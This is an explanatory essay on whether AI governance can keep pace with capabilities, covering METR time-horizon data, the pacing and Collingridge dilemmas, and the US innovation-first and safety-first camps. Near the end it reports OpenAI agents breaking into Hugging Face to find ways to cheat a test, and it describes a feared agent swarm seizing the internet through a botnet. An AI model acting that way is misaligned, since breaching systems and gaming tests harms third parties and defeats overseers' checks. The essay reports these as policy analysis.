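# Can governance keep pace with AI? The innovation-first and safety-first camps and the speed of policy

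## The pacing problem and the two communities that dispute it

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutions through which societies steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the argument about it concerns speed. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, improve from month to month, while a law or an international agreement usually takes years. Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" for the general tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern.

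The European Union's AI Act shows how large the mismatch can get. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and as Tekla Emborg noted in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the draft covered only systems with a specific purpose and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and reached 100 million users within two months. In December 2023, the EU's negotiators were still arguing over the models behind it. The final Act generally applies from August 2026. Its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Liu (2026) in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*.

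Meanwhile AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, kept getting better. The testing organisation METR tracks their time horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR (2026) estimated that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More than six years separate the Commission's proposal from December 2027, long enough at that pace for ten doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by about a thousand. This calculation extends METR's trend two years past its data, and an agent that handles tasks a thousand times longer isn't necessarily a thousand times more dangerous. Still, the worry is understandable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, cites a *New York Times* article from September in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge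 complains that "there are no adults in this room."

Others find some relief in the same dates, because a law finished in 2021 would have covered the wrong systems.

### Pacing, control and evidence

The standard statement of the pacing problem predates the current AI boom by a decade. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant (2011) argued that technologies were developing faster and faster while the legal system was, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock, agency rulemaking ossified, and courts moving very slowly. Marchant expected that some problems would fall under obsolete rules and others would escape meaningful oversight altogether.

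American air-pollution law shows how a rule can become outdated even without a new invention. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), the book that contains Marchant's chapter, describes how Congress tied its requirements for meeting clean-air targets to a particular ozone standard. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard. Congress made no allowance for the revisions, so enforcing the requirements as written would become absurd once the standard changed. Congress could have avoided this simply by expecting science to advance.

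People often confuse the pacing problem with the older Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out in 1980. He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One reason is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the firms and users who gather around a technology as it spreads have an interest in keeping it as it is.

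Collingridge still thought some control was possible. He proposed corrigibility, which meant preferring decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods for achieving this, including keeping more than one technical option open and managing entrenchment. On this view, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that depend on specialised infrastructure.

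The third idea, the evidence dilemma, comes from writing on AI itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to write. Policymakers who act on thin evidence may entrench measures that don't work or that do damage, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A United Nations panel of 40 scientists reached much the same diagnosis in a preliminary report in July 2026, summarised by CADE (2026). According to UN News (2026), the panel added that by the time enough data exists to support a regulation, the technology may have changed so much that the data describes something people no longer use.

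If a parliament could pass any statute overnight, the pacing problem would mostly vanish, but Collingridge's dilemma would remain. In a technology's early years, the parliament still wouldn't know what to write, and in later years it would still face everyone who had built a business or a habit around the technology. Collingridge's dilemma also doesn't require fast technology. One of his historical cases was the car, which took decades to spread.

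The evidence dilemma is narrower than either. It concerns which of two mistakes to risk in a decision at a single moment. It resembles the early phase in Collingridge's account, where the danger of waiting is losing control. But in the evidence dilemma, the danger is the harm that occurs during the wait, even if control remains just as easy. Someone who thinks AI companies will always be simple to regulate can therefore dismiss Collingridge's concern and still worry about the evidence dilemma.

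### What counts as lag

To measure any of this, one needs a clock with a definite start and stop. Governance lag, as used here, is the time between the first demonstration of a capability or harm and the day a binding rule on it can be enforced. It has four stages:

1. **Recognition.** Officials come to see that there is a problem.
2. **Proposal.** A body with the power to do so puts forward a rule.
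3. **Enactment.** A legislature or regulator adopts the rule.
4. **Enforceability.** The rule's duties take effect, and an authority can act against those who break them.

The stages stall for different reasons. Recognition depends on information, much of which is held by companies. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading developers have more capable systems in-house than the public can use and keep many internal test results private. A capability may therefore first be demonstrated where no official can see it, and faster parliamentary debate would not help officials notice it. Enactment depends on bargaining, as the dispute over general-purpose models in the AI Act showed. Enforceability depends on transition periods and on whether an agency has the staff and technical standards it needs.

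Other definitions of the lag give different answers. Liu, who writes about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, divides it into three parts: observational (the time until officials can see the effects of a deployment), institutional (the time until institutions respond) and distributive (the time until help reaches the workers or regions that need it). Liu also treats a response as having happened sooner in some cases, because opening a formal regulatory review or funding an adjustment scheme counts as a substantive response, though public statements and preliminary consultations do not. Estimates that define the lag differently may therefore not be comparable. Liu also warns that, whichever definition is used, a government may respond quickly to the deployments it can see and miss most of the rest.

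Tort, contract and criminal law already apply to AI companies while new rules are pending, though Bengio and colleagues think it uncertain how well they fit, since harms are hard to trace to particular design choices. There is also plenty of soft law, meaning standards, codes and pledges that set expectations but that courts cannot directly enforce. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their frontier models in 2025. The UN panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide, and found that people rarely test whether they work. Under the definition used here, a voluntary pledge does not end the lag, but it may well reduce the harm that occurs during it.

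### Innovation-first and safety-first

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that debate over AI policy quickly splits between those who want to remove barriers to development and those who put safety first. Both sides have a case, and each supports it with a favoured example from recent history.

The innovation-first side sees more danger in regulating AI too early or too heavily. An early rule is a guess about a technology that its own makers don't fully understand, and it can be hard to change once it becomes law. Regulation can also delay medical advances or keep companies from being founded, and these losses are hard to see. Small firms may give up under paperwork that a large firm can absorb. Large firms can also help to write the rules, a pattern that the economist George Stigler described in 1971 and that economists call regulatory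 capture. In the United States, this side also fears losing an economic and geopolitical race. Its favourite example is the internet of the 1990s, which American policy largely shielded from regulation and which grew into modern electronic commerce. People who hold this view can accept that AI causes harms, but they would rather deal with harms that have actually appeared, and use existing law where it is enough.

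People on the safety-first side see the greater danger in building more capable AI before anyone can make it safe and oversee it. Researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output, or give the numerical assurances that other safety-critical industries often have to provide. A developer that pauses for more testing loses ground to competitors, and the harm from a failure often falls on people who never chose to use the product. If a failure were large enough, there might be no chance to learn from it. Their favourite precedent is social media, where they say two decades of light regulation and protection from liability contributed to a mental health crisis and to the weakening of democracies. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Emborg wanted policymakers to explore an emergency brake on highly capable AI in case they need one. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general,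 told governments "do not wait", UN News (2026) reported from the launch of the panel's findings.

Many people stand between these two camps or hold parts of both positions. Someone can want light regulation for software that schedules hospital appointments and strict regulation for a model that could help a novice make a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues, whose work safety advocates often cite, note that acting too soon can entrench ineffective rules. Both camps also fear that a mistake will become fixed before anyone can correct it, though their disputes tend to hide this similarity. The innovation-first camp worries about bad laws and the safety-first camp about bad technology, and Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible seems to apply to both.

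### The argument from lag

The claim that governance cannot keep pace with AI is usually made in a sentence. Written out, it needs at least four premises:

1. AI capabilities grow exponentially.
2. Rulemaking takes a roughly fixed number of years.
3. Rules fitted to old systems fail on new ones.
4. The resulting gap causes serious harm.

If capability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *L* months from drafting to enforcement, capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) before the rule is enforced. With a doubling time of seven months, that factor is about 35 for a three-year process and about 6 for an eighteen-month one. Small changes in *L* or *d* have a large effect on the factor, which is one reason people who agree on the general picture can disagree about how bad it is.

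The popular phrase "the widening gap" needs more support than it usually gets. If both numbers in the formula stay constant, the law is always the same number of doublings behind, so the gap widens in absolute terms but not in proportion. Governance falls further behind in proportion only if AI progress is speeding up or, as Marchant thought, lawmaking is slowing down.

The evidence for exponential growth depends on how growth is measured. METR's researchers say their trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. They had measured human completion times for only 5 of their 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Bengio and colleagues think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically.

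How long rulemaking takes is also an empirical question, and an easier one to check because governments date their documents. Bengio and colleagues say that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The premise that this time is fixed is doubtful, because a process that takes five years in quiet times might take much less after a disaster, or much more if the parties can't agree.

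The disagreement over whether rules fail on new systems is partly a disagreement over what law is. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the pessimistic case that rules are slow to arrive and also rest on a picture of the world that is out of date by the time they do. Compute thresholds are an example. They place a model under a rule once its training has used more than a set amount of computation, but developers have since learned to improve a model by spending more computation when it answers a question, so the threshold may no longer pick out the models its drafters had in mind. By contrast, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) stresses that legislatures amend and repeal laws and judges apply old words to new facts, so the content of law changes without anyone starting from scratch. The same paper accepts that AI systems very unlike today's would bring the pacing problem back.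 Much also depends on how a rule is drafted, since a ban on fraud stays applicable longer than a numerical threshold written into a statute.

The premise about serious harm is the most disputed, and dates alone can't settle it. It requires that harm occurs during the gap, that a timely rule would have prevented it, and that the rule would not have done comparable damage. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives some reassuring examples from environmental history. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, yet control did catch up, and the article counts most such cases as successes. That success depends on the delay causing no sudden collapse or irreversible loss. Among the cases that have gone worse, the article lists technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and hard to define, and general-purpose AI looks rather like one of those.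 The two camps tend to disagree about whether AI's harms would be gradual and reversible enough to allow a similar delay.

The two camps can agree about exponential growth, slow lawmaking and rules that are outdated by the time they take effect, and still disagree about what to do. Someone on the innovation-first side can conclude that legislatures should write fewer rules, while someone on the safety-first side can conclude, with Emborg, that slowing the technology should also be an option if oversight cannot speed up enough.

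## How fast AI capabilities grow

The usual evidence that AI improves exponentially is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it because models kept improving on standard tests, or benchmarks, but it remained unclear what the scores meant outside the tests. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could complete tasks that take people about two seconds, and its GPT-5, released in 2025, could complete tasks that take them about three hours.

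### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. One task, which takes a person about eight hours, is to write custom graphics-chip code that speeds up a program for trade executions without breaking any of its functions. METR takes the geometric mean time of the successful attempts at each task. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated to get its score.

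Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls as the task gets longer. In simplified form:

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the term in the inner brackets is 1 and p is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The agent is more reliable on shorter tasks. Its chance of success is 80% when *t* = *h* × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of *h* if β is 1.

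A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents tend to finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. METR first put the horizon of an agent running on GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, that agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each problem, so staff who already knew the code would probably need less time than the figures indicate.

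### From seven months to 131 days

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits an exponential trend. In 2025 it found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, but recent models have improved faster. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published by METR in January 2026, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on 228 tasks, up from 170, with more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

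The two estimates differ because METR changed its tasks, not because AI sped up. Its figures for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its figure for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between older and newer models steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The doubling time drops to 89 days for models released since 2024, though METR gave no confidence interval for that estimate. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme results, and this changed its measurements.

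METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days relies on human completion times that METR treats as exact. A blogger tested the effect of this assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time can stay stable despite such errors because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts an exponential trend up or down without changing how fast it doubles. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if, for example, METR's strongest people worked on its hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler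 did not have the data to test this.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that multiplying the time a task takes a human by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for an AI. On METR's tasks, difficulty barely rises between about two minutes and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. METR's revised time horizon for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 is about three and a half minutes, so some of the quick growth since then may reflect this easier range. But it can't explain all of the growth, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached more than five hours in November 2025.

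### What a rule misses while it is being written

The newer, shorter doubling times (*d*) make the factor 2^(*L*/*d*) much larger for a rule that takes time *L*. At 131 days per doubling, a year contains about 2.8 doublings, which gives a factor of about 7 (2^2.8), and three years contain about 8.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 3.3 times | 35 times |
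| 131 days (since 2023) | 7 times | 330 times |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | about 5,000 times |

Even within METR's confidence interval for the 131-day estimate, the three-year factor could be anywhere from about 110 to about 1,200.

If a legislature wants the horizon to grow no more than tenfold before its rule takes effect, the rule must take effect within about 3.3 doubling times, which is roughly 23 months at the old pace and 14 months at the newer one.

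None of these factors measures danger, and a longer horizon doesn't increase danger at a fixed rate. A few extra hours of horizon might make no difference to a model's ability to break into a bank, or might be enough to give it that ability. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but starting from different levels.

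### Running out of hard tasks

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved most of the longest software tasks at least some of the time, so METR couldn't use them to determine how much further the model could go.

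In May 2026, METR added a notice that its existing tasks don't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. At 131 days per doubling, a model line's horizon grows from 12 hours to 16 in less than two months. By August, METR still had no published horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. METR has limited staff and doesn't promise to test everything, so a missing figure isn't evidence of a weak model. Still, the best-known measure of AI progress became least informative for newer models, which a regulator would especially want to know about.

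In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on some capabilities and weaker results on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and nobody knows how much of that progress carries over to work that can't be checked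 this way.

### Other measures of speed

Judgement includes choosing which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the outcome, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, wrote and ran the code so that programming ability wouldn't affect the score. At least two of 24 human experts also attempted each problem, and only the best human attempt counted. Claude Opus 5.5 matched those best attempts with less than half the experimental computing (a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much.

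That multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The models' final scores on the same benchmark show no break in the trend, with performance doubling every 14.6 months. The first measure implies sixteenfold growth in a year, and the second less than twofold. Diminishing returns are a likely explanation. Late in a project, a slightly better result can take much more computing, so a model with a slightly higher final score may need far less computing to match an expert's score. *TasteVal* supports a claim of rapid acceleration only in efficiency, which matters a good deal to a company with a limited supply of chips.

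Computing power is easier to count. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. By its figures, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown more slowly than either since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year, which doubles it every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

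Computing capacity grew more slowly after 2023, while METR's measured time horizon grew faster than its long-run trend. Companies may have been using their chips better, or directing more of them to the most advanced models. Either way, counting chips is a poor substitute for testing what a model can do, which is a problem for rules that rely on compute thresholds.

### The pace inside Anthropic

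Public measurements also miss models that companies haven't released. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), their main conclusion was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times. They thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research.

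The evaluators used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise no change in pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

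If the time horizon also began to double twice as often, the growth factor in the formula would be squared, and a year's growth would rise from seven times to nearly 50 times. The Anthropic finding doesn't establish this, since it uses a different scale, but it gives some support to the claim that governance is falling further behind in relative as well as absolute terms.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research labour would have to speed up about tenfold to double the overall pace of AI progress. Capability depends on training computation and on the methods for using it, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or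 about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The estimate is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally reported, but people are not always good judges of their own productivity, and Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain.

Controlled evidence is only beginning to appear. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either would help compared with working without AI.

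### Test results and everyday work

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about what agents do for its own researchers. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to grow more slowly than coding speed or the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

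OpenAI followed this in November with a report on where its agents still perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) relays the report's finding that agents independently completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model efficiently. METR's estimates alone would have suggested a much better result on research tasks that short.

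In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that this discrepancy undermines the charts. He calculates that METR's trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own work. Google's internal figure was lower still. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. He extrapolated from the Epoch index instead of using direct METR measurements, Anthropic's models may be well ahead of the other two companies', and some of the tasks in the company data may have been impossible. Even so, if an agent completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, its success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer, so the length of a task is a weak guide to whether it will succeed.

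More code also may not lead to much more progress. One explanation, from a LessWrong discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, was that easily produced code lets a team test more ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. If coding takes up half of a project and the other half can't be shortened, even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

### Which speed governance has to match

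Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the speed of AI research is the wrong thing to watch. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is the slow step. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners rearranged whole buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes can kill people, because organisations there need evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

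If they are right, governments have more time than METR's curve suggests. Most harms would appear as AI was put to use, and regulators could watch them emerge in particular industries. OpenAI's figures fit this view fairly well, since other parts of the work limit the gains even at a company that builds the agents and wants to use them. Spending on AI, however, suggests faster adoption. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. Paying for AI is a form of adoption, but it doesn't show that customers' organisations have become much more productive.

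The adoption argument is much weaker for risks that don't depend on widespread use. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen could do harm with only one such user, however slowly hospitals adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defences against misuse work better further downstream. For instance, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, but an email filter can catch the fraud. Their reply is convincing for phishing, where filters exist and one failure is survivable, but less so for a pathogen, where the downstream defences are vaccines and hospitals.

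Other risks may arise before any customer has access to a model. If AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, it is doing so through internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of its models. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not delay this.

How fast policy must move therefore depends on what it regulates. A rule on how employers use hiring software can follow adoption, and a few years' delay may even help by showing lawmakers which problems are real. A duty to test every new frontier model has to keep up with releases. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and a single METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Rules on internal deployment would have to move fastest, because they would have to keep up with capabilities themselves. Regulators who don't do their own testing would also depend on what developers choose to show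 them, and at Anthropic even METR could not publish most of its best evidence.

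## How the innovation-first and safety-first camps have moved apart

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and several well-known AI researchers, but no leading laboratory stopped. That October the investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. By then, people who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible were calling themselves accelerationists.

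The laboratories didn't fully align with either document. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also blames some of the people who raised alarms in 2023 and 2024 for the reaction against them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says they used the language of religion and science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

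### Who wants what

Investors provide much of the innovation-first side's money. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that would preempt, or override, state AI laws.

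The innovation-first camp's most powerful members are in government. President Donald Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation, as Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, would leave much of the regulation of AI to product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

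Anthropic is the most prominent company on the safety-first side. It wants a federal law that requires independent tests of frontier models and lets the government block dangerous ones. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC network set up to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network but ruled out spending that money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The camp also includes state legislators such as Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, and the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists. Some safety researchers have left Anthropic because they think the company is part of the problem.

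OpenAI has leaders on both sides. Its president funds a campaign for light regulation, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the industry needs to slow down. Researchers outside the companies don't all agree with each other either. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly gives the innovation-first side a reason for patience, but people can hold that view without supporting Leading the Future's programme.

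### Why they disagree

The two camps make very different forecasts. Amodei fears that by sometime between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Trump thinks people are warning about things that won't happen. A three-year legislative process would seem absurdly slow to anyone who believed Amodei's forecast and largely unnecessary to anyone who believed Trump's.

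Each side can cite the other's financial interests as a reason to doubt its forecasts. A testing law would burden start-ups more than large laboratories, and venture capital firms own shares in many start-ups. Anthropic and OpenAI are also preparing stock market listings that could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars, ABC News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Hardly anyone with inside knowledge is therefore disinterested, though this doesn't show that anyone is lying about the risks.

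The two camps differ less over China than they first appear to. Both Trump and Amodei want the United States to stay ahead. Trump thinks that requires speed, while Amodei thinks democracies can protect their lead by denying China advanced chips, which would give American companies room to be careful. They therefore disagree partly about how well export controls work, and evidence could in principle narrow that disagreement. It is harder to see what would settle how much of the lead is worth giving up for a given gain in safety.

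### Anthropic moves from disclosure to binding tests

Anthropic's position has changed quickly enough to illustrate the pacing problem. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Amodei says in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a detailed law written at that time would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks.

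Amodei had seen this happen at his own company, Anthropic, whose voluntary safety policy set requirements for future models in advance. He says that under such a list, requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from it. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, and up to this point his reasoning could have come from the innovation-first camp.

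Anthropic responded in 2025 by supporting transparency laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that legislators could use the evidence to write narrower rules later. It backed SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, and then SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence existed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software weaknesses created risks for banks, infrastructure and national security. The essay calls for rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for certifying aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

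In the essay, Amodei worries that policymakers have begun to act but that their early actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI. He doesn't explain how he arrived at a year, so the figure is best read as an informed guess. Anthropic's own record makes the guess believable. The company was still helping to pass a transparency law in early 2026, but by the summer it had decided that transparency was no longer enough. If METR's 131-day doubling time holds, policymakers who are a year behind are writing rules for agents with a seventh of the current time horizon.

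Amodei doesn't want more regulation everywhere. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, and he fears that the agencies won't keep up when AI produces many more candidates. For medicines and other products that AI helps to create, he worries more about rules that are too slow and strict than about rules that miss a danger. He and Andreessen would probably agree on drug approval, at least.

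### The September call to slow down

Three months later Amodei went further. In his June essay he had warned against getting ahead of the evidence, but two developments over the summer changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the work of building better AI, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while looking for information that would help them cheat on a test. The break-in did little lasting damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its limits could have caused a catastrophe. He says milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

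He was also under pressure from his own staff. A few days before the essay appeared, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", as Murphy (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. On Friday 11 September another former employee, Joe Benton, published his reasons for leaving. ABC News quotes him on why he thinks his former colleagues are trapped. If a careful company stops, less careful people take its place, and if it carries on, it may take part in enormous harm.

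Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. Advocates of "pacing the frontier" use the term to mean deliberately slowing capability gains in the most advanced models, which is a proposed remedy for the pacing problem. Anthropic immediately committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The rest of the plan depends on other companies and on governments, including China's.

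Support came within hours. Musk, who runs the AI company SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators too. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, then called for a national testing law and a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Garekar also counts leaders at Google among the supporters.

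Sacks replied that companies that want to slow down should simply do so. "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote, in a post that the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes with approval. He suspected the companies of wanting a suspension of antitrust law so that they could form a cartel, and a regulator's approval that would shield them from product liability. He thought the market already gave companies enough reason to make their models reliable. Customers don't want a model that attacks strangers, and a company whose model did so would face huge claims, so he considered it good business after Hugging Face to trade some power for reliability.

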